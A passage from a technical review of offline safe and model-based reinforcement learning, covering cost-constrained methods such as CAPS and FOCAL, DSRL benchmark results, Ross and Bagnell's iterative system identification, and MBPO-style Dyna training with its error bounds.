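$$r' = r - \lambda\big(c - (1-\gamma)b\big)$$

The term $(1-\gamma)b$ spreads the limit evenly over the discounted steps. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Each adjustment therefore relies on a cost estimate for a policy that nobody has run. Chemingui and colleagues consider these estimates highly unstable, and their practical method avoids them by choosing adaptively among a few fixed values of $\lambda$.

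An earlier method from the same group shows why cost is harder to estimate than reward. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, CAPS, which uses one policy that maximises reward and another that minimises cost. At each step, CAPS adds the cost so far to the estimated future cost of each policy's action, discards actions that would exceed the cost limit, and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If both actions would exceed the limit, CAPS takes the one with the lower estimated cost.

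CAPS takes its estimate of future cost from the training of the cost-minimising policy. When the researchers instead used separate fitted Q-evaluations of both policies, the estimated cost of every action often exceeded the limit, so CAPS fell back on the action with the lowest estimated cost and collected little reward. Using fitted Q-evaluation only for reward barely reduced performance. Reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, whereas cost estimates have to be accurate enough to compare with a fixed limit.

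If its cost estimates are perfect and some policy can meet the cost limit $b$, CAPS is guaranteed an expected cost of at most $b + T\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is the most that chance in a single step can change the lowest achievable future cost. In a 1,000-step task with a limit of 20, an $\epsilon$ of 0.02 raises this bound to 40, twice the limit.

### What happens when the policies run

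After offline training, researchers usually test the policy in a simulator, where they can count violations directly. The standard benchmark is DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), by Zuxin Liu and colleagues. CAPS used a version with 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots navigate around hazards or keep to a speed limit; eight from the similar Bullet-Safety-Gym; and nine driving tasks in MetaDrive. Each dataset mixes safe and unsafe episodes with high and low rewards.

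DSRL rescales reward so that the recorded episode with the lowest reward scores 0 and the one with the highest scores 1, regardless of their costs. It divides the average total cost per episode by the cost limit, and a policy passes if the result is 1 or less. The limit applies to the average and does not ban unsafe steps, so with a limit of 10, a policy can pass while taking ten unsafe steps in every episode.

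Even by this lenient measure, most methods in the CAPS comparison failed often. Chemingui and colleagues averaged the results over three cost limits, with three training runs for each and 20 test episodes per run. Behaviour cloning, which ignores the limit, passed 10 of the 38 tasks. COptiDICE, which corrects for differences in state visitation under a cost limit, passed 7. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which generates actions for a requested reward and cost, passed about half. The better version of CAPS passed 34.

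Tighter limits were much harder to meet:

| Cost limit (Safety-Gymnasium / other tasks) | Tasks CAPS passed, of 38 | Tasks CDT passed, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 25 |

At the tightest setting, even CAPS failed on more than half of the tasks. Safety engineers would presumably want a limit tighter still.

### Learning which states are still safe

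Two recent methods try to recognise danger before a violation occurs. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, score each recorded step by the largest cost in the steps that follow it, discounted by their distance in time. At their usual settings, the method labels a step unsafe if a violation of cost 1 follows within 14 steps. A generative model then produces further unsafe examples, along with unfamiliar states and actions. For all of these, training pushes the average cost value above one threshold and the average reward value below another:

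$$\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s,a)] \ge \epsilon_{\text{cost}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Q_R(s,a)] \le \epsilon_{\text{rew}}$$

On nine DSRL tasks, the method always stayed within the limit, with an average reward of 0.72 and a normalised cost of 0.08. CDT's average reward was slightly higher, at 0.74, but its average cost was 1.11. The method covers unfamiliar states as well as actions, but only those its generator produces, and the policy may reach different ones. The safety labels also record what happened under the behaviour policy, so a state from which that policy recovered is labelled safe even if the new policy would not recover from it.

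Keswani and colleagues learn a hazard value instead, an estimate of the worst violation that would follow if the policy did its best to avoid one:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \min_{\pi}\max_{t}\, h(s_t), \qquad h(s) = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } s \text{ has no cost}\\ 25 & \text{if it has}\end{cases}$$

A state is feasible if some policy could avoid violations from there indefinitely. The FOCAL method trains the policy for reward in states that look feasible and to reduce the hazard in the others, penalising distance from the recorded action in both cases. When it runs, the policy generates 16 candidate actions, rejects those with a positive hazard value and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward, much like a run-time filter. It also samples less widely as the estimated danger increases. On one car-navigation task, this narrowing reduced the normalised cost to 0.80, compared with 1.36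 to 1.63 with a fixed sampling width.

FOCAL met the limit on all 26 tasks in its comparison, with limits of 10 and 5. The only other method to do so was FISOR, which also estimates feasibility but is slower. FOCAL earned more reward than FISOR on average in the two robot suites and about the same in driving.

These averages hide some failures. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's three training runs had a mean cost of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.10. Costs can't be negative, so one run must have had a cost nearly twice the limit while the other two had costs near zero. Keswani and colleagues measured missed warnings on three tasks. Of the actions followed by a violation later in the episode, between 12.5% and 25.7% had passed the hazard-value check. Some of those violations may have resulted from later actions, but the researchers say that the method does not guarantee safety in every state.

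Results from different papers are also hard to compare. Tao and colleagues report a normalised cost of 2.31 for FISOR on AntRun, while Keswani and colleagues report 0.03.

### What pessimism gives up

Enough pessimism will make almost any policy safe by making it useless. CPQ, which treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe, met the limit on all nine driving tasks in the CAPS comparison, but its reward was below that of the worst recorded episode every time. Tao and colleagues varied how early their method starts to treat a step as unsafe:

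| Unsafe threshold (lower is more cautious) | CarCircle: reward / cost | PointGoal2: reward / cost | AntVelocity: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.03 / 2.40 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 1.21 / 2.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The middle setting is clearly the best of the three, but the researchers could learn this only by running the policies. Someone with only logs would have to choose the threshold without the results in this table, and the best threshold might differ between tasks.

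Ni and colleagues object to pessimism on broader grounds. Offline training often comes before further learning, such as fine-tuning in the real system. A policy that gives near-zero probability to every unrecorded action will rarely try one during that learning, so it may never discover which are good. They argue that in such cases offline training should produce a starting point for the later learning, which they call an adaptive policy prior. This policy would remember what has happened since deployment, keep some probability on uncertain actions and revise its behaviour when they turn out badly.

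One way to build it is to consider every environment that fits the logs, weighted by its probability. The delivery robot from the earlier example would treat both worlds as possible. It might try the shortcut through the loading yard and permanently abandon it at the first sign of trouble. This could also help in unfamiliar states, where a policy with memory can detect that its actions aren't working.

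The policy then has to learn on the real system, where the robot's first trip through the yard may cause harm that later adaptation can't undo. Ni and colleagues reply that an adaptive policy can still avoid risk, but a policy under a strict ban could try the shortcut only if it could detect the danger before causing any harm.

Current offline policies also don't reliably make good starting points for further learning. Jeen fine-tuned several pre-trained policies with 250,000 steps of real interaction, and none of the methods consistently improved on its starting performance. This supports the complaint that present methods don't prepare a policy for further learning. But Ni and colleagues offer a research agenda, and no one has tested whether their alternative would do better under a cost limit.

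## Planning in a model fitted to another policy's data

MOPO and MOReL train a policy inside a learned dynamics model and discourage it from going where the model is uncertain. An engineer who can still use the real system can instead run the new policy, record where it goes and refit the model. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) derived guarantees for planning in a model with and without this extra data. System identification is the control engineering term for building a model of a system from observations. "Agnostic" means that the guarantees hold even if none of the candidate models matches the real system exactly.

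### Low model error, bad controller

Suppose a delivery van takes the motorway on 99.9% of its recorded trips and a mountain track on the other 0.1%. The true cost of a trip is 10 by motorway and 50 by the track. A model fitted to these trips predicts the motorway cost correctly but, with so little data on the track, predicts a cost of 5 there. Its average error on the recorded trips is 0.045. A planner that minimises predicted cost takes the track every time, which raises the average error to 45, a thousand times higher.

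If the model had been wrong by the same amount in the other direction and predicted 95 for the track, the van would have stayed on the motorway and the error would have done no harm. Planning, like selection among candidate policies, favours errors that make an option look better than it is. Ross and Bagnell expect such errors mainly where data is scarce.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured this effect in a world model trained on expert trajectories. Their planner used gradient descent to adjust a sequence of actions so that the predicted distance to a goal shrank, and they then ran the same actions in the real simulator. On 50 new maze problems, the predicted distance fell as planning went on, but the true distance did not. A slower planner, which samples many action sequences and concentrates on the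 best ones, showed almost no gap between predicted and true distance in the same model. The gap therefore depends on how the planner searches as well as on the model.

### The batch theorem

Ross and Bagnell first analyse a method they call Batch. It samples state-action pairs from an exploration distribution $\nu$, such as an expert's flights, and records what happens next. It then fits a model $\hat P$ and plans a policy $\hat\pi$ in that model. "Cost" here means whatever the controller minimises, which may or may not include safety. The cost function is known, so the method only has to learn the transitions. For any comparison policy $\pi'$, the theorem gives

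$$J_C(\hat\pi) \le J_C(\pi') + \epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{C^{\hat\pi} + C^{\pi'}}{2}\, H\, \epsilon_{\text{model}}$$

- $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is how much better $\pi'$ does than $\hat\pi$ inside the model. It is at most zero if the planner finds the best policy there.
- $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the average L1 distance between the predicted and true next-state probabilities, measured on the exploration data.
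- $H$ converts prediction error into total cost. For costs between 0 and 1 it equals $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 9,900 at $\gamma = 0.99$.
- $C^{\hat\pi}$ and $C^{\pi'}$ are the concentration coefficients of the two policies, meaning the largest density ratio between each policy's state-action pairs and the exploration data.

The proof splits the difference in cost between the two policies into three parts: the difference between their predicted costs, which is $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$, and the two errors in predicting each policy's cost. It limits these errors with the simulation lemma, a standard result that *The Virtues of Laziness in Model-based RL* (Vemula, Song and colleagues, 2023) also uses to derive the bound. Each error is at most $H/2$ times the average model error on the states and actions that the policy actually produces. The engineer has measured model error only on the exploration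 data, so that measured error must be multiplied by each policy's coefficient.

The coefficient $C^{\pi'}$ measures how well the exploration data covers the comparison policy. It is unavoidable, because no method is guaranteed to match a policy that spends its time where there is no data. It equals 1 when the data comes from an expert and $\pi'$ is that expert. The other coefficient, $C^{\hat\pi}$, measures the mismatch between the data and the policy that planning produces. Nobody can know it in advance, because the policy depends on the model, which depends on the data.

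Suppose the data come from an expert, the planner is perfect, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the model error is 0.0001, which means the model misplaces one twenty-thousandth of the probability. If the learned policy visits the expert's states in the same proportions, $C^{\hat\pi}$ is also 1, and the policy costs at most about 1 more than the expert. The limit on this excess cost rises to 25 at $C^{\hat\pi} = 50$ and to 99 at $C^{\hat\pi} = 200$, almost the largest possible total cost of 100. The van's coefficient was 1,000. These figures come from an upper bound, but Ross and Bagnell show that some systems reach it exactly.

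Under a safety limit, there is no comparison policy to consider. If the planner keeps the predicted cost within $b$, the same argument limits the true cost to

$$b + \tfrac{1}{2}\,C^{\hat\pi} H\,\epsilon_{\text{model}}$$

The unavoidable coefficient has gone, and the troublesome one remains. At $C^{\hat\pi} = 50$, the policy could exceed its limit by about 25.

More data of the same kind reduces $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ only to the error of the best candidate model, and it does not reduce $C^{\hat\pi}$. If all the engineer's data comes from running an existing policy, $C^{\hat\pi}$ can be infinite and the planned policy can be arbitrarily worse than the existing one.

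Uniform exploration covers every policy that planning might produce, so it is often the best choice for Batch, as Ross and Bagnell note. But the coefficients can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs. The helicopter in their experiments has 21 state variables and four controls, so with just ten values for each there are $10^{25}$ pairs.

### Refitting on the policy's own states

The iterative method extends DAgger from imitation to model learning. Its training targets are the true next states observed in the real system, instead of the correct actions supplied by an expert.

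In each round, the algorithm plans a policy in the current model. It then collects new samples, half from the exploration distribution and half from running that policy in the real system. It adds these to all earlier data, refits the model and plans again. According to *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is common to fit a model to a mix of learner and expert data and then plan in it.

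$C^{\hat\pi}$ disappears because half of each round's new samples come from the current policy $\pi_n$. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the error of round $n$'s model on that round's new samples. The model's average error in the states $\pi_n$ visits is then at most $2\epsilon_n$, with no density ratio needed. Bounding the error in the comparison policy's states still relies on the other half of the samples, so $C^{\pi'}$ stays. Adding the two prediction errors gives at most $C^{\pi'} H \epsilon_n$.

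A model can still be badly wrong about the states its own policy reaches, because it was fitted before that policy ran. But those states then join the data, and later models have to account for them. With a no-regret learner, as in DAgger, the average error approaches $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$, the error of the best single candidate model on the combined data. The resulting guarantee is

$$J_C(\bar\pi) \le J_C(\pi') + \bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + C^{\pi'} H\,(\epsilon_{\text{class}} + \epsilon_{\text{regret}})$$

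where $\bar\pi$ picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random at the start of each rollout, $\bar\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ is the average planning error, and $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$ shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The best policy in the sequence does at least as well as $\bar\pi$. The last one often does too, though the proof covers it only if the visited states settle down.

With the numbers used above, the permitted excess is about 1 no matter how far the learned policy moves from the expert. The comparison favors the iterative method, though, because its models have to fit the learned policies' states as well as the expert's, and they may not be able to achieve an error of 0.0001 on both.

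### Why half the data still comes from exploration

Running the current policy corrects underestimated costs. The van takes the track, the trip costs 50, and the next model predicts a cost close to that. This does not work for overestimated costs, because if the model wrongly predicts a cost of 95 on a good road, the van never uses that road and collects no evidence against the prediction. Exploration data from good policies provides that evidence.

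Exploration data also has to remain a constant share of the dataset as it grows. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed a similar loop in 2005, but with expert data in the first round only. After 100 equal rounds, that data is 1% of the total. If no candidate model fits all the data, fitting can then produce a model that is less accurate in the expert's states because it fits the rest slightly better. Ross and Bagnell therefore keep the two sources balanced throughout.

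### What the candidate models have to achieve

Under the guarantee, either the method finds a good policy or no candidate model has a low error on the combined data. In the second case, the engineer learns that he needs a better class of models. Batch gives no such signal, since its model can have a low training error while its policy fails.

Low model error is a demanding requirement when $H$ is 9,900. Vemula and colleagues built a small decision problem in which only the first action matters, because it determines whether the system ends up in a heavily penalized state. They compared a model that was right only about the first action with one that was wrong only about that action. Fitting by likelihood, as the 2012 method does, selected the second model because it made fewer errors overall. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based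 Reinforcement Learning*, report that a model's predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions it leads to.

The planner can fail too. *Agnostic System Identification for Monte Carlo Planning* (Talvitie, 2015) showed that the method may perform poorly with a suboptimal planner, and separated the two problems in a simple shooting game. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) repeated the comparison with a version of the game in which the bullseyes move. The planner estimated each action's value from 50 random rollouts of 15 steps.

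| Method | Fixed bullseyes (a perfect model is available) | Moving bullseyes (no perfect model) |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell's method | Poor | Poor |
| Variant adapted to the planner | Good | Poor |
| Variant also trained on the model's own faulty predictions | Good, but worse than the variant above | Good |

In the moving version, the model's only unavoidable error is in the direction a bullseye is moving, because its input is just the current image. But one misplaced bullseye produces an image unlike any in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse. Within a few steps, whole targets vanish from the predicted images, so the planner finds no benefit in shooting.

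### Learning to fly a simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested their method on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator. One task was to hover for 20 seconds despite random forces, with either no control delay or a one-step delay. The other was a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles a vertical axis four times with its nose pointing at the axis. All the models were linear. With the delay, no such model could be correct, because the next state also depends on earlier controls.

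The researchers tried three exploration distributions: the desired trajectory with small random disturbances to states and controls, an expert controller's flights, and the same expert's flights with noise added to its controls. The hover experiments used 100 samples per round, for 50 rounds without delay and 100 rounds with delay. The funnel experiments used 500 samples per round for 100 rounds. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times.

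The iterative method beat Batch in all three settings with every exploration distribution. In each hover setting, Batch performed well with only one of the three distributions, while the iterative method eventually did well with all of them. One would expect this from the theorems, since only Batch depends on which states its policy happens to visit. Abbeel and Ng's version stopped improving after some initial gains, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack of expert data after the first round.

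On the hover task, the iterative method outperformed the expert. The expert's controller came from a linear approximation of the true dynamics around the hover point, but noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from that point. The learned linear model approximated the dynamics better in the states the helicopter visited.

Vemula and colleagues later reran the helicopter task with a less thorough planner, which improves the policy only along the desired trajectory. This planner produced a better policy than the 2012 method from the same amount of data and with far less computation, but its guarantee depends more heavily on good exploration data.

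### Robot models that predict success

Learned video models of robots now have the same weakness on a larger scale, because their training data is mostly successful demonstrations. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that when a robot fails to make proper contact with an object, pretrained models barely outperform a static predictor.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran the altered versions and recorded which failed. On one set of simulated robot-arm tasks, a released model gave 79% of 484 failed attempts a value above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for predicted success. The model's values were no better than chance at distinguishing failures from successes. These values would give a planner little basis for avoiding the failing actions.

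Training on such altered demonstrations reduced the 79% to 30%, though the share of successes that the model misclassified as failures rose from about 31% to 38%. With equal numbers of failures, the average gap between the model's predicted values for success and failure was 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations, compared with 0.014 after training on fresh failures from running the policy. In Ross and Bagnell's method, the policy's half of the data would supply such fresh failures. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the cycle of planning and refitting, so their results do not test the 2012 guarantee, but they suggest that a model learns more from examples of different actions in the same situation.

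Agrawal and colleagues tried a version of the cycle by running their planner's action sequences in the simulator and retraining the world model on the actual outcomes, but this did not improve gradient-based planning. Adding small worst-case disturbances to the training data worked better, apparently because it made the predicted distance change more smoothly with the actions, which helps gradient descent. These results fit the theorem, since the planner's quality limits its guarantee.

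### The flights that produce the data

As with DAgger, the guarantee applies to the average or best performance of the policies produced over the whole process, and does not protect the system during any particular round. A policy that destroys the helicopter and incurs the maximum cost of 100 raises the average over 100 rounds by only 1.

The version of the algorithm that the theorem covers runs the policy, stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and keeps only the last transition. At $\gamma = 0.99$, collecting each sample therefore takes an average of 100 steps under an untested policy.

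During training for the hover task, Ross and Bagnell stopped any simulated flight that strayed too far from the hover point, because the helicopter would then have needed rescuing. A real helicopter would need a pilot or backup controller that can recover from states absent from the model's training data.

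## How policy and model change each other in Dyna-style training

Ross and Bagnell's method plans a complete policy before it collects more data. Dyna-style training instead alternates between small policy updates and data collection, and refits the dynamics model at intervals. The policy and model therefore depend on each other throughout training, and a fault in either can make the other worse.

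### The loop

1. The current policy acts in the real system. Its transitions go into a replay buffer, which also holds the transitions of all earlier policies.
2. The algorithm fits the dynamics model to the whole buffer.
3. The current policy acts in the model, which generates new transitions.
4. The policy trains on the generated transitions, usually mixed with some real ones.
5. The changed policy goes back to the real system, and the loop repeats.

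Step 4 moves the policy towards whatever the model predicts will earn more reward, including states where the buffer holds little data and the prediction is wrong. When the policy runs again, it collects real data in those states, and the next model can learn from it.

Refitting the model can correct its errors too late. Suppose a robot has learned to walk slowly, and a model fitted to slow walking predicts that leaning further forward always adds speed. The policy may train on that prediction thousands of times before the next refit, and the robot may then fall as soon as it uses the new policy. Data from the falls enters the buffer, where the next refit can use it.

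New data doesn't always correct the model's errors. Suppose an early walking policy falls on its second step every time. The buffer then contains only falls, and the model has no data on successful walking. If the model predicts that all other movements also end in a fall, training on those predictions won't favor any of them, and the next batch of data will be as narrow as the last.

### From Dyna to MBPO

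Richard Sutton proposed Dyna around 1990. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced a later version for neural networks, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), in *When to Trust Your Model*. Most later work on the loop builds on MBPO or is compared with it.

MBPO's model is an ensemble of seven networks. Each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward, and trains on a different random resampling of the buffer. MBPO picks one of the networks at random for each generated step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit an error that only one network makes.

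MBPO draws a real state from the buffer, runs the current policy in the model for a small number of steps $k$, and stores the result. Janner and colleagues call this a branched rollout and describe Dyna as the special case with $k = 1$. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, $k$ rises from 1 to 15 during training. MBPO generates 400 such rollouts for each real step, so each real transition comes with 400 to 6,000 generated ones.

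The policy trains on real and model-generated transitions with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that needs no model. According to *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Shen and colleagues, 2021), real transitions make up 5% of the training data and generated ones make up the rest.

MBPO needs far less real data than SAC alone. On Ant, its performance after 300,000 real steps matched SAC's after 3 million. It needed the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on Hopper and 40 minutes on Walker2d. This also matters for safety because the system spends less time under half-trained policies, although nothing in the algorithm protects it during that time.

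The model has plenty of time to become stale between refits. As Janner and colleagues describe the algorithm, it refits the model once every 1,000 real steps and updates the policy 20 to 40 times per step, so the policy receives 20,000 to 40,000 updates between refits.

### A bound larger than any return

Janner and colleagues began with a guarantee for a simpler version, in which rollouts run in the model from start to finish. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's real return and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model, with rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. Then

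$$J(\pi) \ge \hat J(\pi) - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The model error $\epsilon_m$ is the average total variation distance between predicted and true transitions over the states that the data-collecting policy visits, taken at the time step where this average is largest. The policy shift $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the action distributions of the new policy and the data-collecting policy. If a policy improves in the model by more than the bracketed term, it also improves in reality.

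The policy shift appears twice because the proof makes two comparisons. It compares the new policy with the old one in the real system, and then the old policy in the real system with the new one in the model. Collecting the terms that contain $\epsilon_\pi$ gives

$$\frac{4\gamma r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} = \frac{4r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

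With $\gamma = 0.99$ and both errors at 0.01, the policy-shift term is $400\,r_{\max}$ and the model-error term is $198\,r_{\max}$. The policy-shift term alone is four times the largest possible return, $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma) = 100\,r_{\max}$. Even with a perfect model, the guarantee becomes empty once the policies differ by more than 0.25% in some state.

Part of the excess comes from a loose proof, which lets the distance between two state distributions grow by a fixed amount at every step, even though that distance cannot exceed 1. The coupling argument used earlier for policy updates caps the distance at 1. Using it here would reduce the term comparing the two policies in the real system from $200\,r_{\max}$ to about $50\,r_{\max}$, which is still half the maximum possible return.

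### What branching changes

In a branched rollout, the model has to predict only $k$ steps, so its errors have less time to build up. But the rollout starts where earlier policies went, and the new policy may spend its time elsewhere. Branching therefore replaces some model error with a mismatch in starting states. The corresponding bound subtracts, after simplification,

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma} + \frac{k(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

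The part with $\gamma^k$ comes from the starting states and shrinks as rollouts get longer, while the part with $k$ comes from the model and grows. Apart from the common factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, each extra step removes at most $\epsilon_\pi$ and adds $\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$, so the best rollout length is always zero, which means not using the model.

Janner and colleagues traced this to the assumption that model error rises by $2\epsilon_\pi$ when the policy shifts. They tested the assumption by fitting a model to one policy's data, training the policy further, and measuring the model's error on the later policies without refitting it. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data, so extra data improved predictions in nearby unfamiliar states as well as in familiar ones.

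If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the current policy, the quantity to subtract becomes

$$2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^{k}\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

Now a one-step rollout improves the bound whenever $\epsilon_{m'} < \epsilon_\pi$. The table gives both versions of the bound in multiples of $r_{\max}$, for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_\pi = \epsilon_m = 0.01$. It uses an invented value, $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.005$, for the model's error under the current policy.

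| Rollout length $k$ | With the assumed rise in model error | With $\epsilon_{m'} = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 200 |
| 1 | 208 | 199 |
| 15 | 266 | 187 |
| 69 | 518 | 169 |
| 200 | 1,231 | 227 |

Even the best entry, 169, exceeds the largest possible return of 100. The revised bound supports using a model that generalises well, but it guarantees little about the resulting policy and isn't suitable for choosing the ideal rollout length. On Hopper, 200-step rollouts were fairly accurate, yet policies trained on them did worse than policies trained on shorter rollouts. Single-step rollouts kept much of MBPO's advantage.

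Janner and colleagues also checked whether policies exploited model errors. On Hopper, a trained policy's returns in the model correlated closely with its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. Short rollouts from real states seem to have prevented the exploitation of model errors that occurs in long-range planning. The best rollout length depends on the system. Lai and colleagues found that even two-step rollouts hurt performance on versions of these tasks in the PyBullet simulator, and MBPO also performs poorly on a second benchmark.

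### A model for every past policy

MBPO fits its model to the whole buffer and weights old and new data equally, so the current policy's share of the data shrinks as the buffer grows. The expert's share shrank in the same way in Abbeel and Ng's helicopter method.

In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) trained MBPO on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and tested its learned model on two sets of real transitions. One set contained 1,000 transitions from each policy so far, and the other contained 1,000 from the current policy alone. The model predicted the first set well but was clearly less accurate on the second. The second set matters for rollouts because only the current policy generates them.

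They also plotted the states and actions of policies from different stages of training with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions and places similar points close together. The policies' clusters barely overlapped. t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups, so the plots show that the policies covered different regions, but not how far apart those regions were.

To test whether unfinished training explained the gap in accuracy, Wang and colleagues saved the model and buffer at several points, trained the model until it stopped improving, and tested it on newly collected data. The error barely fell. They attribute the gap to the model's limited capacity, some of which is used to fit data from old policies. The gap could also come from states that the current policy reaches but no earlier policy visited, and a bigger network would not help with those.

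### Weighting data by distance from the current policy

Their remedy, Policy-Adapted Dynamics Model Learning (PDML), gives more weight to data from policies that resemble the current one. Let $\xi_i$ be the average total variation distance between the actions of past policy $i$ and those of the current policy $k$, measured over the states in the buffer. Each past policy gets

$$w_i = \frac{1/\xi_i}{\sum_{n=1}^{k-1} 1/\xi_n}$$

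The current policy's distance from itself is zero, so PDML sets its weight by a separate rule. That weight is a chosen number $\alpha$ or the largest weight among past policies, whichever is greater. PDML then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

For example, suppose the three past policies are at distances of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The inverses are 2.5, 5 and 10, which add up to 17.5, so the weights are 0.143, 0.286 and 0.571. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the current policy gets 0.571, and dividing by the total of 1.571 gives the final shares:

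| Policy | Distance from current policy | Share under equal weighting | Share under PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.4 | 25% | 9% |
| Second | 0.2 | 25% | 18% |
| Third | 0.1 | 25% | 36% |
| Current | 0 | 25% | 36% |

The average distance between the training data's policy and the current one falls from 0.175 to 0.109. Taken literally, Wang and colleagues' performance bound implies putting all the weight on the nearest policy. They don't do this because each policy runs too briefly to produce enough data to fit a model on its own.

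The rule compares actions because distances between visited states are hard to estimate from so little data. Policies that choose similar actions usually visit similar states, but not always. In the earlier example of a fork in the road, the two policies' actions differ by only 1% on average, yet the policies share almost no states. PDML would give the old policy's data a high weight, although nearly all of it comes from a road the new policy rarely takes.

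Adding PDML to MBPO raised the final return on all three tasks in the table. The middle column shows results for a simpler rule that gives older data less weight, using the best of four decay rates.

| Task | MBPO | With weights that decay with age | With PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Simply favouring recent data accounts for 30% to 60% of the improvement. PDML learned up to twice as fast as other methods on Hopper and Humanoid, but about as fast on Ant. On Humanoid, it lengthened training from 70.8 to 72 hours.

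The model's one-step error on the current policy's data also fell on the three tasks where it was reported, so the weighting did improve the predictions. PDML uses the same weights to choose the states where rollouts start, which reduces the mismatch in starting states that branching introduces and may also have helped. The returns don't separate the two effects.

Wang and colleagues warn that a model specialised in this way may generalise poorly on tasks that require exploration. Specialisation could also be a safety problem. Early policies are often clumsy, so their data may include most of the falls and collisions. As the policy improves, PDML gives that data less weight, and the model may get worse at predicting what happens when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues measured reward and prediction error, which would not reveal this problem.

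### Fitting and training as a game

Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the loop as a game between two players. One chooses the policy to maximise return in the model, and the other chooses the model to minimise prediction error on that policy's real data:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi, \hat P) \qquad\qquad \min_{\hat P}\; \ell(\hat P, d^{\pi})$$

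Here $J(\pi, \hat P)$ is the return in the model $\hat P$, and $\ell$ is the average KL divergence between true and predicted transitions in the states the policy visits. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its choice alone. The gap between the best policy $\pi^*$ and the equilibrium policy is then at most of the order of

$$\epsilon_{\text{plan}} + \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{model}}}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}D_{TV}\big(d^{\pi^*}_{P},\, d^{\pi^*}_{\hat P}\big)$$

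More computation and data can shrink the planning error $\epsilon_{\text{plan}}$ and the model's error $\epsilon_{\text{model}}$ on the current policy's states. The last term is the difference between the states the best policy would visit in reality and those it would visit in the model. Neither player optimizes this term, because the game includes no data from the best policy.

A poor policy and a poor model can therefore sustain each other. The delivery van that avoids a good road because its model rates it as worse than it is has reached an equilibrium. The van takes only the motorway, and its model predicts those trips perfectly, so the measured error is zero. Rajeswaran and colleagues call the last term unavoidable for methods that seek the best policy overall. They suggest starting rollouts from a wide range of states, which serves much the same purpose as Ross and Bagnell's exploration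 data. On a real machine, this also means putting the system into those states.

In this game, each update to the policy or the model changes the other's objective, so the size and order of the updates can determine whether training settles. Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four update schemes on simulated robot tasks, including turning a valve-like object with a three-fingered claw and repositioning a pen in a robot hand.

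| Model update | Policy update | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small step | Small step, at the same time | Learned slowly, with fluctuating performance |
| Best fit to the current policy's data | Best policy for the current model, at the same time | No consistent progress |
| Best fit to the current policy's data | Small step afterwards (policy as leader) | Stable and fastest |
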